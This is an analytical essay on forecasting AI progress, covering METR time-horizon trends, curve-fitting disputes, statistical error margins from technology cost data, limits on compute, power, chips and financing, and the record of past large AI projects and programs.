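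The average squared error was 27 for the single sigmoid, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favors the sigmoids because METR chose its line to minimize errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the score uses errors in the horizon itself. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the latest systems. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20% adds about 47 times as much to the total squared error as predicting double GPT-4's four minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, that their two-part model had more parameters, and that they had tested every curve on the data they used to fit it.

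The single sigmoid failed almost at once. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this curve placed in June 2025. The best systems just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 92 and 110 minutes, so the ceiling was somewhere above three hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the paper's date, though its interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 followed eleven days after the paper, at about 12 hours, with an interval that started at 5.3 hours.

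The two-part model allowed more growth. On METR's old seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's 137 minutes would have grown to about seven hours by July 2026. The reasoning term can at most double after its inflection point, so the plateau was probably not far above 14 hours. METR's November figure was about 40 hours. METR's newer task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but an increase of that size would not close the gap.

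Their more general argument is still useful. Ge and colleagues proved that if total capability is the product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points, it keeps growing fast until the last one flattens. What looks like one exponential could be a series of breakthroughs, and would end when the breakthroughs did. But in the simplified version they proved, the growth rate falls each time a component passes its inflection point, so the line on a logarithmic chart should bend downward well before the plateau, whereas Epoch AI found that it had bent upward. The fitted model accounts for this by switching reasoning on partway through, so it describes a breakthrough after the fact and cannot predict the next one.

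The paper was retitled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, but its abstract still describes the goal as showing that exponential forecasts are fragile, which is a weaker claim. METR explains its own choice of curve by saying that when a sigmoid is fitted only to its early, exponential-looking part, small differences in the data can give it almost any ceiling.

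### How long an unexplained trend should last

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that people tend to predict the end of an exponential at whatever moment they happen to be looking. For years, United Nations forecasters expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of solar installations. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so we can't infer from them how often such forecasts fail. He accepts that every exponential ends, as the rise in the airspeed record did. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then ramjets, which topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

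Alexander would rather forecast from causes. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when an outbreak will slow down. For a trend that nobody can explain, he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that such a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. If it has run for T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

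s / (T + s)

This follows from assuming that we are equally likely to be at any point in the trend's life. When s equals T, the chance of a break is one half, so the median remaining life is T. (The average is infinite, so Alexander's "on average" has to mean the median.) Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019. After seven years, the chance that the trend breaks within another two is 2/9, or 22%.

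The answer depends heavily on the starting date:

| Trend starts with | Years by 2026 | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|---|
| The deep learning revolution, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Reasoning models, late 2024 | 2 | 50% |

All four dates are defensible. The last row matters most for the working-month milestone, because the early dates for that milestone rely on the fast growth of recent years. Someone who uses the doubling time since 2024 cannot also cite the seven-year record as support.

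The assumption of a random moment is doubtful too. People started watching METR's chart because growth had become dramatic, which may happen more often at some stages of a trend than at others. The formula's 22% is the chance of any change in the trend, including a speedup, not just a plateau.

Forecasters also know something about what drives progress. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes part of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A laboratory that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets fifty times as much reinforcement learning from the same budget, but after that it can at most double the share. Lindy's law doesn't use this kind of information, so it is best kept as a starting point for forecasters who know nothing about the causes.

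### A margin of error from 53 technologies

To find out how often trends hold, someone has to check a large set of them, including the dull ones. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

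Here μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is the random shock in year t, with standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate in a random walk because each year starts from where the previous one ended, whereas in an ordinary fitted trend line a bad year has no effect on the next.

To forecast τ years ahead, take the average of the last m yearly changes, multiply it by τ, and add the result to the latest value. The accumulated shocks contribute K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated average is also uncertain, with variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ contributes another K²τ²/m. Since K has to be estimated from the same m changes, Farmer and Lafond add a correction:

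expected squared error = K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

They then tested the formula on past data by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the five yearly changes before the forecast date. The errors grew with τ, the number of years ahead, as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. At the longest ranges, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

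The test was easier for trend forecasts than real forecasting would be. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude it.

For AI, the trend since 2019 gives seven yearly changes. METR's record is too short to measure K well, so this example uses a value of 0.5, which means that growth in a typical year is off by a factor of about 1.65.

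| Years ahead | τ + τ²/m | After the correction | Typical error in the time horizon | If squared errors are twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.71 | factor of 1.9 | factor of 2.5 |
| 5 | 8.57 | 12.9 | factor of 6 | factor of 13 |

A real one-year forecast gives a rough comparison. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure was about twice that.

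On the 196-day trend, the working-month milestone falls at the end of December 2027, a little over a year after METR's November report. An error of a factor of 1.9 is 0.94 of a doubling, which moves the date by about six months in either direction. A factor of 2.5 moves it by nearly nine months, giving a range from spring 2027 to September 2028.

Even that margin could be too narrow. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks. Extending that relationship to METR's 196-day trend gives a K of about 1.0, which means an error of about a year in either direction. However, none of the 53 improved that fast, and METR's record has been smoother than a K of 1.0 would suggest.

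The formula needs more than three yearly changes, so it doesn't work for the trend since 2024. Quarterly changes would supply more observations, but neighboring quarters are unlikely to be independent. Forecasting from cumulative production instead of time doesn't help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

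### Reasoning from the task instead of the trend

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some degree and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions, so a forecast that extrapolated from it would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

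Erdil makes the same complaint about an economic forecast by Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (about 20%) by the share of that work that would be worth automating (23%) and by the expected savings. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better version of 2024's AI, but not for systems that can do new kinds of work.

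Erdil's alternative starts from what a task should require. The human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, or 10²⁴ operations in total. AI training runs passed that total around 2023, so the remaining requirement is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. A limit from physics implies that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total, and Erdil expected that to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, then argued that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

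The 20% is less certain than its basis in biology suggests. The figure of 10⁴⁵ is an upper limit on what evolution could have used, not an estimate of what it did use, and lowering it to 10⁴⁰ raises the answer to 30%. The method also assumes that every order of magnitude is equally likely because we don't know better, much like the assumption behind Lindy's law. It is more useful for predicting which tasks AI will master first. Erdil expects AI to do well where it has plenty of data and evolution gave people no special talent, so it should do better at scientific reasoning than at moving around a room.

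Straight lines are useful for forecasting because their errors can be measured. Farmer and Lafond needed no theory of any of the technologies they studied, while experts on nuclear power underestimated its costs by a factor of about three for decades. Recent attempts to improve on METR's straight line have missed in both directions. The sigmoids predicted progress that was too slow. A faster-than-exponential curve in the scenario *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August, as commenters noted on *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Two failures are limited evidence, but they suggest that a forecaster needs a specific reason, backed by evidence, to depart from a straight line.

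For the working-month milestone, the straight line is the better guide, because METR's tasks are mostly of a kind that AI already does. The line can't forecast when AI will do a job such as designing evaluations, at which it has so far failed, because a series of zero scores has no trend to extend and is consistent with success in one year or in twenty.

### When the process behind a trend changes

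Time horizons have grown because companies spent more, improved their methods and found new ways to train, and the growth will last only as long as those causes do. Farmer and Lafond's margins allow for some changes in trend, because several of the technologies they studied changed trend abruptly and the measured errors include the resulting forecast misses. The margins are therefore a fair allowance for ordinary surprises, such as a shortage of chips or a training method that stops producing gains.

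The record of the 53 technologies is a poor guide to the effect of AI speeding up its own development, because most of those technologies did not help improve themselves. Cheaper beer, for example, did not make anyone better at brewing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's view that Anthropic's recent progress has been 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, probably mostly because AI is doing AI research.

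## Asking whether compute and money can keep growing

Much of the growth in time horizons has come from more compute, and spending on that compute has risen fast. Trends in compute can go out of date quickly, as the one OpenAI published in 2018 did.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) charted the largest training runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. The compute used in these runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, but that it would be a mistake to be confident this would happen soon.

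By OpenAI's own figures, the limit was close. It thought the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If the cost doubled every 3.4 months, a $5 million system would become a $1 trillion system in five years. Chips that improved by a third each year would have delayed that by less than a year. Two months after OpenAI published, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth could last.

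In 2024 Epoch AI found that growth in training compute at the frontier had already slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year, a doubling every 5.8 months. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from there, it would have reached 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, a fifteenth as much.

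Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. Developers could scale up quickly by using more existing chips, until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. The choice of AlphaGo Zero as the endpoint also mattered, because it used most of its compute to simulate games and Epoch AI excludes it from its main trend as an outlier.

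Forecasts of a slowdown have also gone wrong. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, later argued that developers would have to rely less on increasing compute. The largest language models have kept growing about fivefold a year since 2020.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

The compute in a training run is the product of four things:

compute = spending on chips × chip speed per dollar × length of run × share of top speed achieved

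The last factor has changed little. For the others, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs have grown 3.5 times a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. A training run costs more when it uses more chips or uses them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of runs has grown 1.4 times a year. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives growth of 2.5 times a year in spending on chips.

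| Component | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Spending on the chips used in one run | 2.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |
| Length of the run | 1.4 times |
| Product | 5.2 times |

The periods behind these figures differ, so the close match with the measured fivefold growth is partly luck. But the product of the first two rows, 3.7, is close to the 3.55 that *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, calculated separately by counting the chips in successive training systems, from GPT-4's to one planned for 2026.

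Run length is the component most likely to stop growing. A developer who starts a long run is largely stuck with the methods and chips of the starting date, while a rival who starts later gets better ones. Suppose methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate r, and the run has to finish on a fixed date. A run of length L then delivers effective compute proportional to

L · e^(−rL)

which is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI takes 3 times a year for methods and 1.35 for chips, so r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, about 8.6 months, and on the past trend runs reach it around May 2027. Without this component, compute would grow 3.7 times a year unless developers bought chips faster to compensate. The end may have come already, since Epoch AI has also cited reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months.

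### Power, chips and data

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, asked whether anything would stop training compute from growing by a factor of 4–5 each year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as the largest in 2025. Epoch AI judged this feasible, with investment as the main uncertainty.

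The largest runs of 2025 drew over 100 megawatts. If the trend continues, the largest runs of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, more than almost any power plant produces. Epoch AI expected developers to meet this demand by spreading each run across several sites and by adding gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries, but it said that runs beyond a few gigawatts might not be manageable by 2030. Construction has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, slightly faster than the projection requires.

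Time may limit growth more than electricity does. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so companies have to commit to sites for 2029 before they know how much their 2028 models will earn. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will therefore build in steps and wait for results between them, and that each larger step will take longer. Delays at particular data centers add further time.

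Chip supply is growing more slowly than training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In 2025 the scarce inputs were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory now makes up 63% of an AI chip's component costs.

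Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while because a single run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose compute per run grows fivefold a year and chip capacity grows 2.5-fold. If runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, the share of chips one run uses grows by a factor of only 1.43 a year (5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 2.5) and reaches 15% in 2030. If runs stop getting longer, the share doubles every year and reaches 80%. No developer is likely to get that much of the world's AI chips for one model, so a limit on run length could cause a shortage of chips that would otherwise be avoided.

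The leading laboratories have been gaining share in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined compute started at 20% and quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the total.

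Data looks like the least restrictive of the physical limits, at least for the kind of work METR tests. Training sets have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, and people have published between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of text, which frontier runs could use up before 2030. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that images, audio and video would perhaps triple the supply. Developers have since come to rely more on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of practice to train its reasoning model R1.

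Training on synthetic problems works best when the answers can be checked, so a shortage of human data should slow progress on METR's tasks less than progress in areas such as management or research strategy. Nobody has shown how far skills learned this way carry over to those areas.

### Paying for it

The money comes mainly from hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest fleets of data centers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. AI accounts for most of the increase, though not all of the spending goes to AI chips.

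Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle used to pay for construction out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found their combined capital spending growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, with spending overtaking cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Axios reported in *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) that they had already raised $255 billion from investors by June, more than twice the total for 2025.

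Investors have also lent to much younger companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project. Lenders lent $34.5 billion for the chips alone. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%.

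Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2027, but the financing arrangement is more fragile over a longer period. If demand for AI fell short, three things would happen at once: Anthropic would have trouble paying, the chips held as collateral would lose value, and Broadcom's own sales would fall.

Analysts expect spending to level off. Vanguard shows a consensus of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion in each year to 2030. But analysts have been far too cautious recently. Their consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI's projection from the trend was more accurate, though over a shorter period. In February, Epoch AI forecast $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the result was $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

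Yet the trend can't continue to 2030 without a transformed economy. Growth of 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $4.9 trillion in 2030, around 15% of today's US economy. Spending in 2030 will probably be between that figure and the analysts' flat forecast.

The flat line is still useful as a low case. Suppose the computing power of new chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year through 2027. After that, spending stays constant and only chip performance per dollar improves, by a factor of 1.49 a year. If no chips wear out, the world's total computing power would grow by a factor of 1.9 in 2028, 1.7 in 2029 and 1.6 in 2030. Its exponential growth rate would be about half the recent rate or less.

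### How much better methods contribute

Algorithmic progress could keep capability rising if compute growth slowed. It is harder to measure than compute because methods, unlike chips, can't be counted. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023, with an extra term that let later models get more out of the same compute. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, which, combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, makes effective compute grow about 14 times a year.

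*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) infers algorithmic progress another way. It estimates how much a time horizon lengthens with extra compute when methods stay the same, and attributes the rest of the growth in METR's data to better methods. This puts algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year. Unlike the earlier estimate, this one includes gains from training done after pretraining. But its 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37 times a year, so its agreement with the earlier figure does little to confirm that figure.

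The bigger dispute is over whether these gains are separate from compute at all. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured the effect. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

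Suppose, for example, that two methods perform equally well at some small amount of compute. Let C be compute relative to that amount, and suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−0.05) with the old method and as C^(−0.06) with the new one. To match the new method at C, the old one needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, so the new method is C^0.2 times as efficient. The gain is 2.5-fold at 100 times the starting compute and 100-fold at 10 billion times. Researchers who compared large models would therefore report 40 times as much algorithmic progress from the same invention as those who compared small ones.

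If most gains are like this, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who projects the two separately will be too optimistic. The evidence comes mostly from one transition years ago and from small experiments whose results were extrapolated to much larger scales. It does not establish whether newer advances, such as reasoning training, work the same way. Epoch AI points to a second way that algorithmic progress depends on compute, since researchers need compute to discover and test new methods.

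### From slower compute to slower time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built their forecast on that second kind. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the multiplier from better methods, so that AC is effective compute. They assume that

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, λ measures how much experiments speed up the improvement of methods, and β, which is above zero, measures how much harder methods become to improve as they get better.

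Write g for a continuous growth rate. The first equation gives

g_Y = ε · (g_C + g_A)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. It can hold steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so that λ · g_E = β · g_A. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the system gets close to this balance within months. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at the same rate g, then

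g_Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies that ε was constant. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute.

If compute growth slows from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its continuous rate halves, from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 2 (0.69). The time horizon then grows half as fast, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. If compute growth slows only to tripling every year, the doubling time becomes 8.8 months.

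Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which the press reported in 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed would fall after the slowdown begins.

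The most important assumption is that research labor never limits progress. In the second equation, methods improve only through compute for experiments, so neither more people nor AI systems doing research could speed up the improvement. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6 times a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But with the same values and compute growth starting at four times a year, labor growing nearly sevenfold a year would cancel the slowdown completely. Hiring people can't increase labor that fast, though automating research might.

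There is little evidence that ε is constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in compute. A single slope fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened slightly at the top, and when they allowed for that, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The historical record can't show whether ε is constant either, because two quantities that both grow steadily for six years will look proportional whether or not one drives the other.

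Since the paper appeared, progress has been faster than even its forecast that assumes no slowdown. That forecast reaches one month during 2029, which implies passing 40 hours between October 2027 and October 2028 if the doubling time is seven months. METR's estimate was already about 40 hours in November 2026, roughly one to two years earlier, although on a different set of tasks.

Compute growth did not speed up to match. OpenAI's total capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, but the share going to research and training fell to about half, so compute for research and training grew more slowly than the total. With the paper's values (0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β), the 131-day doubling time since 2023 would have required compute to grow about ninefold a year. Something else must have contributed, most plausibly the arrival of reasoning training. That is evidence against strict proportionality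 and makes 2033 look much too late. The weaker claim that less compute would mean slower progress could still be true.

The slowdown has not begun either. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 total, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If compute growth had halved on the day METR published its November figure, the trend's doubling time would have risen from 131 to 262 days, and the working-month milestone would have moved from August 2027 to May 2028. If growth halves at the start of 2028, as in the flat-spending case, the working-month milestone will already have passed, but a horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) would move from November 2028 to October 2029.

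## From the industry's frontier to a single laboratory's project

The dates for the working-month milestone apply to whichever laboratory reaches it first. An investor in one laboratory, or an official who regulates it, needs that laboratory's own date, which will usually be later and is harder to predict. When one laboratory's training run disappoints, a rival's success can keep the industry's trend going, but the first laboratory is still behind.

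### The best of five attempts

Suppose five laboratories each have a 40% chance of reaching the milestone by some date. If their results are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. If the five always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%.

Real laboratories are somewhere in between. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, raise money in the same capital markets, and copy each other's methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all released their own within six months. A panic among lenders, or a training method that stopped producing gains, would hurt all of them at once. But a chip shortage can also hurt one laboratory while helping another, because chips that one fails to get may go to a rival.

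A simple model shows how much these ties matter. It includes a setback that hits every laboratory and assumes that their results are otherwise independent. In every row of the table, each laboratory's overall chance is 40%.

| Chance of the shared setback | Each laboratory's chance if it happens | Each laboratory's chance if it doesn't | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40% | 92% |
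| 25% | 10% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 5% | 75% | 61% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

Two forecasters could therefore agree about every company and still be 30 points apart on the industry.

The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose five equally capable laboratories have the same expected date, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ. Then, approximately:

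- Average lead of the earliest over a typical laboratory: 1.16 · σ · √(1 − ρ)
- Standard deviation of the earliest date: σ · √(ρ + 0.45 · (1 − ρ))

If σ is six months and the errors are independent, the earliest laboratory arrives on average seven months before a typical one, and its date has a standard deviation of four months instead of six. If the correlation between the errors is one half, the lead and the standard deviation are both about five months.

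METR's trend follows the best systems, so the August 2027 date already includes this advantage. Adding the lead back gives a date for a typical one of the five: March 2028 if the errors are independent, or January 2028 if their correlation is one half. The six months is an assumption, but recent delays have been about that long.

### What happened to other large projects

A company usually forecasts its own project by listing the steps in its plan and adding up how long each should take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view and found that it makes people too optimistic. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes an alternative called reference-class forecasting, which the American Planning Association had endorsed the year before. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how far each missed its plan, and uses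 the distribution of those misses to adjust the new plan.

Among 107 major infrastructure projects, the average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5% after planners adopted the method. Some of that drop is automatic, because planners who expect overruns ask for bigger budgets. The drop shows that the estimates improved, but not that the projects became cheaper.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has found that most of them miss their plans. His article for the Cato Institute reports that nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget and describes misinformation about costs, schedules and benefits as the norm. Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget* covers a broader set of projects, of which 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. These percentages don't show how large the misses were, because a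 project that finishes a week late is counted the same as one that finishes ten years late.

Cost overruns vary by type of project. In the 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report average overruns of 1% for solar power, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power. Solar farms stay close to budget because builders repeat the same small unit thousands of times. In information technology, the 18% of projects that run more than 50% over budget raise the average, because they run 447% over on average.

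The case for applying these figures to AI is strongest for data centers. A gigawatt site is a construction project that depends on permits, grid connections and turbine deliveries, and its promoters have the usual incentive to announce optimistic dates, since these help them raise money. But the computing halls hold rows of identical servers, which makes them more like a solar farm, so a forecaster should expect the worst delays in the power supply.

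Training a model differs from building a bridge in that a laboratory can abandon a disappointing run and start another within months, and may still learn something useful from the failure. Nobody can specify in advance everything a model will be able to do, so the benefits can exceed the plan as well as fall short of it. Laboratories also rarely publish a budget and a target for a particular model, and without those, outsiders cannot measure an overrun.

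Flyvbjerg's figures are for correcting plans, so a forecaster shouldn't apply them to a measured trend. METR's chart plots systems by the date they appeared, which already includes any delays their developers had. Adding a typical overrun to the August 2027 date would count those delays twice, but adding one to a company's announced date would be reasonable.

### Two government programs of the 1980s

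Governments have promised large advances in AI before. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build parallel computers that reasoned using formal logic. Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* that the project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. Its stated goal was integrated hardware and software for the major computer applications of the next decade. The early plans included machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

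Some American experts took these plans very seriously. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing from the United States. Japan did not take the lead, and ordinary processors improved so quickly that there was little market for special logic machines.

Whether the project failed depends on which goal we judge it by. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praises its technical results, including the large gains it demonstrated from parallel computing. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that critics were wrong to judge it by its lack of commercial results, because its main purpose was basic research for the international community. Its stated aims included original research, but also systems suitable for real applications, which it did not deliver. The project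 also trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, according to a *New York Times* article reproduced by San José State University.

The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the military research agency DARPA. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar program that worked on chips, computer designs and software together. DARPA promised the Army robotic vehicles, the Navy software to help commanders run a battle, and the Air Force an automated assistant for its pilots.

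People inside DARPA disagreed about making such promises. The Good Science Project recounts that Robert Kahn, who led the agency's computing office, thought it nearly futile to name applications in advance because the technology was so uncertain. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also understood the uncertainty, but he named applications anyway and persuaded Washington to back the program.

DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the Strategic Computing program before what War on the Rocks calls its "eventual collapse". The website AIWS judges that the program met some specific targets but missed its overall goals. The blogger Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's standard history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), that the program may have come too early to overcome its bottlenecks. That seems plausible for robotic vehicles, which did not carry paying passengers without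 a driver until decades later.

The two programs are a good example of correlated outcomes. They had separate budgets, staff and governments, but both relied heavily on the AI of the 1980s, which reasoned with rules written by people, and both were limited by that decade's computers. A forecaster who treated them as independent attempts would have been far too confident that at least one would succeed. The programs are a weaker guide to how a laboratory will perform today, because each followed a ten-year plan that officials had to defend, while a modern laboratory can change direction after every model.

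### Recent AI projects and their promised dates

More recent projects are closer to what a forecaster needs. The table lists five that disappointed people or fell behind schedule.

| Project | Promise or expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion | Microsoft reportedly expected it around mid-2024 | OpenAI released it in February 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta planned to release it in spring 2025 | Meta postponed it, and had moved to a new family of models by April 2026 |
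| xAI's Grok 5 | Elon Musk said it would be out by the end of 2025 | In September 2026 xAI's latest tested model was Grok 4.7 |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro | Sundar Pichai said it would arrive in June 2026 | It was still missing in September, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon instead |
| The Stargate data centers | $500 billion over four years from January 2025, with $100 billion "immediately" | A slow start, then rapid expansion; the deadline is January 2029 |

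GPT-4.5 was disappointing as well as late. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion, and that both fell short of researchers' hopes. The model did not take first place on the ECI when it was released. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, held first place for 98 days, including when GPT-4.5 came out. OpenAI had spent heavily on a larger model and then found that a different training method worked better.

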